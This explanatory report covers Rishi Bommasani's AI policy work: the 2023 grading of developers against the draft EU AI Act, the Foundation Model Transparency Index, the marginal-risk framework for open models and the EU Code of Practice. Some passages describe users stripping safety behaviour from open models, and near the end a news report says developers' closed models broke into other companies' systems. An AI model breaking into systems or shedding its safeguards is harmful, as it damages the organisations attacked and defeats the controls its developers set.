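# Rishi Bommasani, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index and related AI policy work

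## Bommasani, CRFM and the 2023 test against the draft EU AI Act

Rishi Bommasani is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how AI affects society and the economy. His best-known project is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies that build large AI models a score out of 100 for how much they disclose. He has also served as an independent chair for the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI and as lead author of a report on AI policy for California. In November 2026 he co-founded a nonprofit called STABL.

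Bommasani studied mathematics and computer science at Cornell, then earned a doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang and Dan Jurafsky. While still a doctoral student, he became society lead at the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which Liang directs. He is now a senior research scholar at the center's parent body, the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), according to Stanford HAI's *Rishi Bommasani*. Almost all of the work covered in this report concerns foundation models, a class of AI model he helped to name.

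### A new center and a new term

CRFM opened in August 2021 with more than 175 researchers from over ten Stanford departments. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) cited limited access to foundation models as one reason for creating the center. The engineers and computing power needed to train the newest models were mostly in industry, and companies often withheld the data and code needed to reproduce them. The center planned to build open tools for training and testing so that people outside those companies could criticize and improve the models.

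CRFM had a 200-page report ready for the launch, with more than 100 authors, Bommasani first and Liang last. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) defined a foundation model as one that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training usually needs no human labels. A language model, for instance, learns by predicting missing words in ordinary text. Adapting the model can mean training it further on narrower material or just giving it a written instruction. The report's examples included Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3.

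"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" raised concerns about reuse. By 2021 nearly every leading language-processing system was adapted from one of a few models such as BERT, so improvements to BERT and flaws in it both spread widely. The paper called this homogenization. The concern was greater because the models had abilities that nobody had designed. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a prompt, which OpenAI had neither trained it to do nor expected. A company that built a product on such a model therefore took on flaws it could not see, and the model's makers did not fully understand the model either.

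Outsiders knew these models mainly through research papers, demonstrations and leaderboards. But the models affected people through products, which companies ran by their own private practices and often on private data. Google's search engine, with 4 billion users, already used BERT as one of its signals. Bommasani and colleagues wanted deployed models to be tested and audited far more rigorously than models in a laboratory.

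In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang defended the term "foundation model", denying that they were calling these models the foundations of AI. They argued that a foundation is unfinished and may well be shaky, which is why outsiders must be able to inspect it. They also conceded that a new term might obscure the existing criticism of large language models. The center had chosen the name after weeks of debate and a tournament between candidates, including "inframodel" and "pluripotent model".

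By the spring of 2023, AI developers were disclosing less about their models. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 report that it would give no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. Google also left out much about data and compute from its PaLM 2 report. No law required either company to disclose more, but the European Parliament was about to vote for a draft AI Act that would.

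### What Parliament's draft asked for

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before CRFM existed, as a law about uses of AI. On June 14, 2023, Parliament adopted its own version as a negotiating position, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at HAI, said in Tech Brew's *Stanford* (2023) that this was the only version so far with separate requirements for foundation model developers. Stanford HAI's *Analyzing the European Union AI Act* (2023) described the three-way talks in which Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, still had to agree on a final text.

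The next day, CRFM published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), which tested how far ten developers already complied with Parliament's draft. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues searched the draft for "foundation model" and related terms, then read all 349 pages in order. They identified 22 requirements, most of them in Article 28b and Annex VIII.

The team graded 12 of the 22 requirements. Of the ten it dropped, two were trivial (the name of the developer and the name of the model), one repeated another requirement, and one restated general principles that the rest already covered. A duty to keep documents for ten years made no sense for companies whose models were newer than that. The other five were hard to judge before the law took effect. One would have required developers to reach appropriate levels of safety, predictability and cybersecurity, with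 independent experts involved in the assessment, and another called for safeguards against illegal output. The team acknowledged in a footnote that it had left out some of the most substantive duties, so the scores understate how hard full compliance would be.

That left three requirements on data, two on computing resources, four on the model itself and three on deployment. Each carried 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors graded every developer separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. All four authors then settled the differences in discussion and published a justification for every grade.

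### How a developer earned points

The requirement on compute shows how this worked. Parliament's draft told developers to describe the resources used in training, including computing power and training time. *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* turns that into four separate points:

- the size of the model
- the training time, with the number and type of chips
- the total number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOPs)
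- context, such as who supplied the computers

Aleph Alpha, a German company, got one point out of four here for its model Luminous, according to the breakdown in Techzine's *Research*. EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly, must have got at least three for GPT-NeoX, because it got 19 of the 20 points for data and compute combined. A developer that published only what OpenAI put in the GPT-4 report could not earn any of the first three points.

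Six of the twelve rubrics are checklists like this one, while others leave more to the grader's judgment. The copyright rubric, for example, gives one point for a vague acknowledgment tied to "Internet data," two or three for some discussion of specific copyrighted material, and full marks only for separating copyrighted from other data in detail.

### The scores

The score sheet appears in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on AI-generated falsehoods. EleutherAI's total comes from The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act*, and the list of models from Greenberg, in *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?*

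| Developer | Model | Total out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face/BigScience | BLOOM | 36 |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX | 29 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 25 |
| Cohere | Command | 23 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion v2 | 22 |
| Meta | LLaMA | 21 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude | 7 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous | 5 |

The average score is about 20, or 42% of the maximum. Most developers scored poorly, usually 0 or 1, in the same four areas: copyrighted data, energy and compute, risk mitigation, and evaluation. Few said anything about the copyright status of their training data. Figures for energy and emissions were patchy. Many developers listed their models' risks, but far fewer described what they did about them or whether it worked, and none of the ten explained why the remaining risks could not be reduced, although the draft expressly required this.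 Kevin Klyman, the study's second author, told Axios that this was the most concerning result, since without such information nobody can tell how risky some of the models are (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023). Developers rarely evaluated how well their models held up against deliberate misuse.

Open and closed developers lost points in different areas. EleutherAI scored 19 out of 20 on data and compute but only 10 out of 28 on everything else, while Google scored 11 out of 12 on deployment and 16 out of 36 on the rest. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this partly to motive, since groups that release models openly tend to value transparency, while a company with a commercial product may see its training data as a trade secret or a legal liability. The difference is also partly practical. Once anyone can download a model, its developer has little way to see or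 control where it ends up, whereas a company that sells access through its own servers can do both. Meta's LLaMA, which the team counted among the open releases, still scored lower overall than both GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

### Could anyone have complied?

Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers could realistically meet the requirements. Taking the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's grades on each of the twelve requirements gives a total of 42 out of 48. They thought many developers could score in the high 30s or the 40s with plausible changes, which would often take minimal work compared with building the model.

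The figure of 42 is good evidence that most of these disclosures were possible, because somebody had already made them. It is weaker evidence that one company could make them all, because it combines an open project's frankness about data with a closed company's control over deployment. According to the study, those two strengths tend to come from opposite ways of releasing a model. The team also gave no estimate of cost, which was what the draft's opponents cared about. El Atillah (2023), in *AI models don’t comply with the EU’s AI Act*, reported that executives of 150 companies, including Siemens, Renault and Heineken, wrote in an open letter that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Techzine presented the Stanford result as support for the other side. The result is evidence against the claim that the disclosures could not be made, but the study did not examine whether they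 would have hurt European companies.

### How much a score can bear

The team measured developers against its own reading of a law that was not yet in force, so "comply" is a strong word for what it tested. The researchers wrote that this reading was "not genuine statutory interpretation". Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act*, the page that holds their data, adds that nothing in the analysis was legally binding and that much of it would probably diverge from the final rules. Zhang told Tech Brew that the draft did not specify how anyone would enforce it or measure compliance, so the researchers had to devise their own measure.

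Their rubric is stricter than the draft in places. Under the draft, developers had to name the member states where they offered a model. Publishing that list would earn only two points out of four, because full marks required an account of the developer's practice in each country. Greenberg reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each got two points on this item, more than a quarter of Anthropic's total of 7. The energy grades differ more from the draft. Parliament's draft required developers to design models that use less energy and can log their energy use, and it suspended that duty until the EU had published technical standards. The rubric instead gives points for publishing energy and emissions figures. A zero on energy in June 2023 meant that a company had published nothing on the subject, which would not yet have been an offense under the draft.

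The graders also saw only public documents, so a company that tested its model thoroughly but didn't publish the results would score the same as one that never ran a test. That is reasonable for a study of transparency, but it means Anthropic's 7 and Aleph Alpha's 5 don't measure how carefully either company built its models.

*Counter Turing Test CT^2* (2023), an outside paper on detecting AI-written text, called the study commendable but incomplete, because people had assigned the scores by hand and would have to redo them whenever the models changed. It offered its own automatic index as a better measure of risk and mitigation. The complaint about upkeep is right, and CRFM now heads the study with a warning that the results hold only for June 2023. The proposed replacement is less convincing, because an index of how easily software can detect a model's text gives a regulator no information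 about copyright or energy.

The totals are most safely read as a measure of what ten companies had published by June 2023, judged against a standard that four researchers drew from the draft Act. They are fairly reliable for that purpose, since anyone can check the reasons for each grade.

### What survived in the adopted Act

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. That day CRFM published *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, in which Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) compared the final text with Parliament's draft. They counted 25 requirements for what the law now called general-purpose AI models. Most were disclosures, and in substance they largely matched the ones in the draft.

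Parliament had wanted developers to inform the public, but under the adopted Act they report mainly to the EU, national governments and the companies that build on their models. The only public disclosure specific to these models that remained was a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data, which no longer singled out copyrighted material. Instead, the Act required developers to follow copyright law, the only requirement other than disclosure that applied to models without "systemic risk".

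Evaluation and risk mitigation, two weak spots in the 2023 test, became mandatory only for models with systemic risk. By default, a model falls in this category if its training used at least 10^25 FLOPs. Eight models met that threshold, according to estimates available in August 2024. Of the ten models CRFM had graded, only GPT-4 did. Developers of free and open-source models below the threshold were also exempt from many of the other duties. The maximum fine rose from 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million in Parliament's draft to 3% or €15 million, whichever is greater.

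CRFM had lobbied during the negotiations. In December 2023 it proposed two tiers of duties, with the stricter tier for models that had shown a large impact on the market. The adopted Act also has two tiers and, like CRFM's proposal, drops the specific reference to copyright from the training-data summary. These similarities do not show that the negotiators took either idea from Stanford. The Act did not follow CRFM on disclosure to the public, the point the center had pressed hardest. It also left out CRFM's proposals to give independent auditors access to models and to enable users and other outsiders to report harms.

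The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Regulators can now ask for much of the information the graders looked for in 2023, but an outsider repeating the test would still depend on what developers chose to publish for most of the twelve requirements.

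## The Transparency Index in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, four months after the test against the draft AI Act, Bommasani's group published a broader measure that did not depend on any law. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclosed. A second edition, published in May 2024, scored 14 companies on the same questions. The numbers below cover only 2023 and 2024, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) revised the questions and scores fell.

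An index adds up many small measurements of something too broad to measure directly. The UN's Human Development Index does this for countries, and Ranking Digital Rights for technology companies. Stanford CRFM (2023) warned that foundation models could become as opaque as social media had been, and repeat its failures. The researchers hoped that a public ranking would put pressure on companies. They also suspected that some companies said nothing about certain subjects only because nobody there had considered them, so they wanted to give employees who work on responsible AI a concrete list to argue from.

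### From a question to a score

The researchers drew the 100 indicators from earlier research and public debate, and consulted outside researchers before settling on the final list.

| Group | Indicators | Subjects, with the number of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 32 | Training data (10), the people who label or write data (7), computing (7), training methods (4), outside access to the data (2), privacy and copyright measures (2) |
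| Model | 33 | Risks (7), basic facts such as size (6), capabilities (5), measures against risks (5), access to the model (3), limitations (3), trustworthiness (2), speed and cost of running it (2) |
| Downstream | 35 | Distribution (7), impact on society (7), rules for users (5), rules for the model's behavior (3), user data (3), updates (3), feedback (3), user interface (2), documentation (2) |

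For the first edition, the team picked ten influential companies that differed in size, in the kind of model they offered and in how they released it. It judged each company by one flagship model, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI. For Hugging Face it used BLOOMZ, which was built by BigScience, an open collaboration that the company led. The team counted only information that the developer itself had made public by September 15, 2023.

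Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, giving a 0 or a 1 with a source and a written reason. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 decisions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, slightly lower than in the June study) and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had two weeks to contest its scores. All ten replied, and eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each, which raised their totals by an average of 1.25 points. A company's final score is the number of indicators on which it received a 1.

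On the wages indicator, a developer gets a point for disclosing what it pays the people who do "data labor", which includes labeling training data and trying to provoke bad answers from the model, or for saying that it doesn't pay them. In 2023 only Anthropic and Hugging Face got this point. Hugging Face probably got it because volunteers had provided data for BLOOMZ. Meta earned two other points for disclosing where it used human labor and what instructions it gave, but it didn't earn this one because it published no wages.

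### The scores of October 2023

| Developer | Model | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
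| Cohere | Command | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The mean score was 37. Companies disclosed least about what went into their models, earning 22.5% of the upstream points on average, and three companies earned none. They also disclosed much more about their models' capabilities (62% on average) than about risks (24%) or measures against those risks (26%).

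The three developers that let anyone download their models (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) averaged 53% upstream, against 9% for the other seven. They also scored slightly higher downstream, 49% to 43%. This is more surprising because closed companies can see more of how people use their models, though they did not publish what they saw. A lenient rule gave the open developers some help. All three earned the point for counting applications built on the model because Hugging Face's site lists some of them, which Bommasani and colleagues called a poor proxy.

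For 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one company met the criteria, and for 71, more than one did. The researchers took this as a sign that disclosure was feasible and unlikely to seriously harm a business. But the total of 82, like the combined score of 42 out of 48 in the June study, counts disclosures made by different companies. The highest-scoring company was 28 points short of it.

Nobody earned a point on the other 18 indicators:

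- **Training data:** who created it, whether it was copyrighted, how it was licensed, and whether it contained personal information.
- **Building the model:** the total computation, and environmental effects other than carbon emissions.
- **Testing:** evaluations of deliberate misuse, the computation needed to run the model, and whether outsiders could repeat or carry out tests of the safety measures.
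- **Use:** the number of people affected, the industries and countries where they were, general usage reports, how outsiders could get usage data, and how a harmed user could seek redress.
- **Feedback:** summaries of users' feedback and of government inquiries.

This list follows the published score table. According to the paper's text, no company earned the point for copyright measures either, but the table shows that Hugging Face did, and its upstream total of 21 is correct only with that point included.

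### May 2024: companies fill in the form

For the second edition, the team stopped searching the web and asked companies to report on each indicator. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explained in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that a search can miss information, leaves more to the scorer's judgment and takes a lot of work. The team contacted 19 companies, and 14 sent reports in February 2024. Cohere and Inflection, which both scored below average in 2023, declined. As in 2023, two researchers scored every answer. They agreed 85.3% of the time, then discussed the results with the companies for several weeks by email and video call.

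By this time the Index had an advisory board, which gave feedback and guidance. Its members were the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the law professor Daniel E. Ho, the political theorist Danielle Allen, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI auditing researcher Rumman Chowdhury.

The mean score rose to 58 in 2024. StarCoder, a code-writing model by Hugging Face, ServiceNow and their joint project BigCode, scored highest with 85, and Adept scored lowest with 33. All eight companies that took part in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Hugging Face and its partners 32, Amazon 29 and OpenAI 1.

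Companies could now earn points for information they had never published, because the Index would publish it in their transparency reports. On average, each company did this for 16.6 indicators. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 8.2 × 10^23 FLOPs and 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting 207 tons of carbon dioxide. No company had earned the point for total computation in 2023. The indicators do not require an audit of such figures. Writer also reported a total of 910,000 chip-hours, about half of what 1,024 chips would accumulate in 74 days.

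The average score for computing rose from 17% to 51%, and the average for data labor rose from 17% to 50%. Much of the increase for data labor came from three developers that said they used no data workers outside their own organizations. The other 11 averaged 36%, and only Stability AI both used outside workers and disclosed their pay.

Scores on other subjects barely changed, except that the score for outside access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Only the StarCoder group earned points for disclosing the creators, copyright status, licenses and personal information in its data. The only four indicators that nobody satisfied in 2024 were the number of people affected, the industries involved, the countries involved and usage reports.

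Some companies told the researchers that they withheld information because of trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits over data. In other cases they didn't have the information, for example because a supplier of computing power had not given them energy figures. Disclosure could also require approval from lawyers, engineers and executives. A ranking can prompt companies to disclose information they had neglected to publish, but it is unlikely to persuade them to publish evidence that could be used against them in court.

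### Did the Index cause the disclosures?

Comparing the two averages exaggerates how much companies changed on their own. New information accounted for 14.2 points of the average score in 2024. Without it, the average would have been about 44, and the increase from 2023 would have been 7 points instead of 21. Even those 7 points partly reflect a different set of companies, newer models, and public information that the 2023 search may have missed.

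The companies released the new information while answering the Index's questions, which is fairly good evidence that the Index had an effect. AI21 Labs is the clearest case. The team scored the same model, Jurassic-2, both times, so a switch to a more open model can't explain the company's 50-point gain. During the process, AI21 Labs published its first model card (a standard summary of a model's properties) and disclosed its carbon emissions. Hugging Face's gain is harder to interpret because the team scored BLOOMZ the first time and StarCoder the second.

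OpenAI was also scored on the same model twice, and it gained only one point after being ranked and then asked directly for information. The company explained that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it could not detect text from GPT-4. This earned the point because companies get credit on the Index for clearly stating that they don't do something.

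It is harder to show that the 2023 ranking had an effect separate from the request for a report. In an earlier audit of face recognition systems, which the team cites as a model, companies that auditors had already criticized improved, while companies audited for the first time still had large gaps. The Index shows no such pattern, since the six newcomers averaged 57.5, about a point below the eight companies also scored in 2023. The comparison isn't clean, because open developers tend to score higher and made up three of the six newcomers but only three of the other eight. Still, it fits the idea that asking companies for the information mattered more than having ranked them.

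The team had no comparison group of similar companies, and all 14 companies had volunteered. Some said they took part because their customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Bommasani and colleagues concluded only that the Index "likely contributes" to the improvements. That seems right for the documents companies produced for the Index, but the scores can't show whether companies would have kept publishing such documents without being asked.

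### What critics said, and what the team answered

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published the most detailed criticism, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, within days of the first edition. They argued that the Index measured how well a company documented a commercial product. The critique also appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, which had come second in the June study. The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. The paper on BLOOM, the model from which BLOOMZ was made, has more than 350 authors, including Bommasani.

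Much of the dispute was about model weights. Releasing them along with the training data lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but by EleutherAI's count, the Index gave only three of its 100 points for doing so. The Index team replied that releasing weights helps a developer earn six points, including those for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. The critics pointed out that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had five of those six. GPT-4 also earned half the points for methods and for basic facts about the model, although OpenAI was secretive about how it built the model.

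Each indicator is worth one point, so subjects with more indicators count for more. A model's limitations, for example, have three: describing them, demonstrating them and letting third parties evaluate them. The team split questions up this way so that each could have a yes-or-no answer. In the 2023 paper, the team promised to discuss the drawbacks of its weighting, but the section on limitations doesn't discuss them, and the paper leaves this criticism largely unanswered.

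Weighting probably affects the overall order less than the critics feared. The 2023 paper also gives each company's average across 13 major subjects, each counted equally, and the ranking hardly changes, though OpenAI ties with Stability AI and AI21 Labs ties with Inflection. First place depends more on the weights, because Meta beat Hugging Face by one point overall but trailed it by seven on the upstream indicators. A reader who cares most about how companies build their models could reasonably put Hugging Face first.

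A more serious complaint was that the Index had scored BLOOMZ incorrectly. EleutherAI's critique rescores it at 85% instead of 53%. For instance, the scorers gave no point for disclosing who owned the computers, although the BLOOMZ paper names the owner and the model's documentation links to that paper. If the critics are right about the link, BLOOMZ had met the Index's own rule, which accepts information in a document the developer points to. They also objected to the choice of model, since BigScience had built BLOOM specifically as an example of transparent development. The Stanford team acknowledged BLOOM's careful data documentation but found that it did not cover the data added to make BLOOMZ.

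People connected with the project produced the figure of 85, so it is no more neutral than the original score. But a gap of 32 points is hard to dismiss. The 85% agreement between the Stanford scorers shows that they read the rules similarly, but not that an outsider would have done the same or found the same documents. The critics made mistakes too. They overlooked the point for open weights at first, then corrected this. They also complained that the team had not reported how much scores changed after companies objected, although the paper reports the average change.

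Some of the Index's questions suit a company that runs a paid service better than a group that releases a model for download. EleutherAI considered more than ten of them inapplicable to BLOOMZ. Hugging Face could not know how many people used the model or in which industries, and secretly monitoring users would have betrayed their trust. The Index team replied that an open developer could earn points by stating that it did not collect such data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim everything someone might later ask about.

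The 2024 results give some support to both sides. An open project finished first, so the design did not prevent open developers from scoring well. But that project's developers had received the list of questions and could answer each one, including those where the answer was "we don't do this". The makers of BLOOMZ had no reason to write such statements in advance. The Index also leaves out developers that aren't companies, such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, although the team acknowledges that they are often leaders in transparency. Its results on open models are therefore little guide to how research groups perform.

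The Index also awards points for disclosure regardless of conduct. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that a company that discloses paying data workers one cent an hour earns the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it does not. They warned against reading the scores as a measure of responsibility and argued that disclosure is a first step that lets others judge the conduct. They also acknowledged that they rounded most half-points up and that companies might gain easy points without becoming much more transparent.

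EleutherAI thought this made the Index close to a "pay-to-win game", in which a company could hire people to write documents that covered every item but told readers very little. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) partly conceded this in the journal version of the first paper, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, where they added a warning that companies with more lawyers and documentation staff are likely to do better. However, the 2024 ranking doesn't follow company size very closely. AI21 Labs, a startup, was among the top three, while Google finished near the average and Amazon second to last.

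In 2024 companies began choosing their own flagship model, so a company could also have gained points by submitting whichever model it had documented best. The team asked companies to consider cost, capabilities and effect on society, but it could not check whether Phi-2, the open model that Microsoft submitted, was Microsoft's most important one.

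## Open models and advice to governments, 2024 to 2025

The Index scored open and closed developers on the same questions, but in 2024 governments were asking whether the law should let companies release open models at all. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to report on models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the work and asked the public more than 50 questions in February 2024. A week later Stanford HAI announced a paper on the same subject, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024).

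Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Bommasani contributed equally to the paper. The other 23 authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release open models.

### What makes an open model different

The paper counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the training data and code stay secret. It lists five properties that follow from releasing the weights:

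- Almost anyone can get the model. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA to researchers, and the weights leaked.
- Users can customize it freely, which includes training away its safety behavior.
- Users can run it on their own hardware, so a hospital or bank need not send data to the developer.
- The developer cannot take it back, because copies keep circulating.
- The developer usually cannot see or moderate what people do with it.

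The benefits of open models come mostly from access, customization and local use. People outside the developer can decide what the model may do, and can adapt it to private data or neglected languages. Scientists can repeat experiments on a model that no company can retire, and auditors can examine it directly. Products built on customized models may also be less alike, so one flaw is less likely to affect all of them.

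Kapoor and colleagues qualify most of these benefits. Developers of open models don't get the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their models. Weights reveal nothing about labor practices, and some research needs the training data too. More competition among applications would do little to reduce the dominance of the few companies that control chips and computing.

### The six steps

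Marginal risk is the risk that an open model adds to what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. To assess it, Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modeling from computer security. One of their two worked examples is fake sexual imagery of real people, made without their consent:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is individuals or online groups targeting celebrities and people they know.
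2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot running on older techniques had produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. Establish the existing defenses. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates takedowns across them, but the software is already widespread.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can tune an open image model to depict one particular person, and non-experts can then use the result far more easily than Photoshop. They can also get around its safeguards easily. Several incidents had already harmed real people.
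5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Some of these models run on a phone, so recalling them is hopeless. Cracking down on versions tailored for abuse is feasible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people can go on misusing the old ones, and the images may move to encrypted channels.

The paper concluded that open models add considerable risk here and that defenses look hard. It reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that any attacker had succeeded with an open model. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. The paper assumed that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved.

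They then graded seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse. Only the study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues (2023), fully covered all six steps.

| Misuse studied | Steps missing altogether |
|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (personalized scam emails) | Existing defenses, marginal risk, assumptions |
| Cyberattacks | Existing risk, marginal risk, assumptions |
| Disinformation | Existing defenses, marginal risk |
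| Biological weapons | Existing risk, marginal risk, ease of defense, assumptions |
| Voice-cloning scams | None, but four only partly covered |
| Fake intimate imagery | Existing defenses, assumptions |
| Child sexual abuse material | None |

The study of biological weapons, for instance, described how untrained people might obtain a pandemic virus with a model's help, but did not compare this with what those people could find online. Kapoor and colleagues said that such gaps did not make a study wrong. They also said that a study could be included without comparing open models with anything, so some studies received low grades on a question the researchers never set out to answer.

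The grades show that the case for restricting open models was incomplete in early 2024, not that the risk was low. A release is irreversible, so waiting for proof of harm could mean waiting until the weights are out. The paper also applies a stricter standard to risks than to benefits. It has no six-step test for innovation or competition, and it says the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. The framework also has no way to weigh benefits against risks, so it can't alone settle whether to release a model.

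### How small increases add up

The most serious objection is that the baseline shifts with each release. If each of ten successive releases raises some risk by 5% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the total risk rises by 63%.

Deepika Raman and colleagues at Berkeley made this objection in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but call it "a slippery slope" to make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier open releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, warns of the same "boiling frog" problem and asks companies or regulators to set a tolerable level of risk first. Competition can make the problem worse, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research group GovAI, describes how one company's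 weaker safeguards could become an excuse for other companies to weaken theirs.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework already allowed baselines other than the present situation, even hypothetical ones. An analyst could therefore use a fixed baseline, such as web search as it was in 2023, for every new model, but the paper doesn't require one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used.

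Bommasani and Kapoor both helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, which is the nearest thing to a reply from them. It keeps marginal risk as a way to make rules proportionate and adds the fixed limit. That seems the right fix, because the objection rules out a baseline that rises with every release, but analysts can still use the six steps with a fixed baseline.

### What Washington took up

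NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) based its analysis on marginal risk. A risk counted only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for other technology such as search engines, and greater for future open models than for those already released. The last condition is open to the objection that the baseline rises with each release. NTIA partly guarded against this by warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

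NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Its *Recommendations* instead asked the government to track specific risks, set thresholds for each, and consider acting when a model crossed one.

The Stanford and Princeton researchers had a visible part in this. NTIA's definition of marginal risk closely follows the one in Bommasani's submission, which was among 332 comments the agency received. A footnote quotes his definition and cites the paper, which probably helped supply the vocabulary. The same footnote quotes others asking for much the same analysis, including Meta, Microsoft and GitHub, which had a commercial interest in open models.

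President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That March, Bommasani and other Stanford scholars urged the new administration to promote open innovation, in a response listed by Stanford HAI.

### The argument in 2026

Open models have since become much more capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put them about four months behind the best closed models. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those came from China. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, though it drew these figures largely from outside trackers.

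In July 2026, 35 companies signed a letter warning Washington not to over-restrict open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. Two weeks later, the White House showed companies a plan for voluntary government testing before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the plan covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models, though these could face review later if their abilities jump. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had not put Chinese open-model developers on its trade blacklist by mid-October.

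The exemption is hard to justify by marginal risk alone. Xinhua also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems. Those models were closed, but open models are only four months behind and will soon be able to do the same. The 2024 conclusion about software vulnerabilities therefore needs to be reassessed, because it assumed a stable balance between attackers and defenders.

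Developers use the method. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, for its 2025 open release, gave extra weight to what the model added to existing technology and compared the model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found in November that most evaluations still lacked a systematic baseline. It proposes the heaviest scrutiny for open models that surpass the best closed ones and lighter measures for those well behind.

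### The EU Code of Practice

Bommasani advised governments on open models as an outsider, but in Europe he helped draft the Code of Practice. The European Commission appointed him vice-chair for transparency in the first of the Code's four working groups, under Nuria Oliver, the co-chair for transparency. He is sometimes called a "chair", a term that covers all the independent experts who led the drafting. The Commission published the finished Code on July 10, 2025.

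Developers that sign the short transparency chapter promise to document each model, keep the documentation current and retain old versions for ten years. A standard form covers the model's size, design, license, training method and data sources, and the computing power and energy used. Much of this overlaps with the Index's upstream and model indicators.

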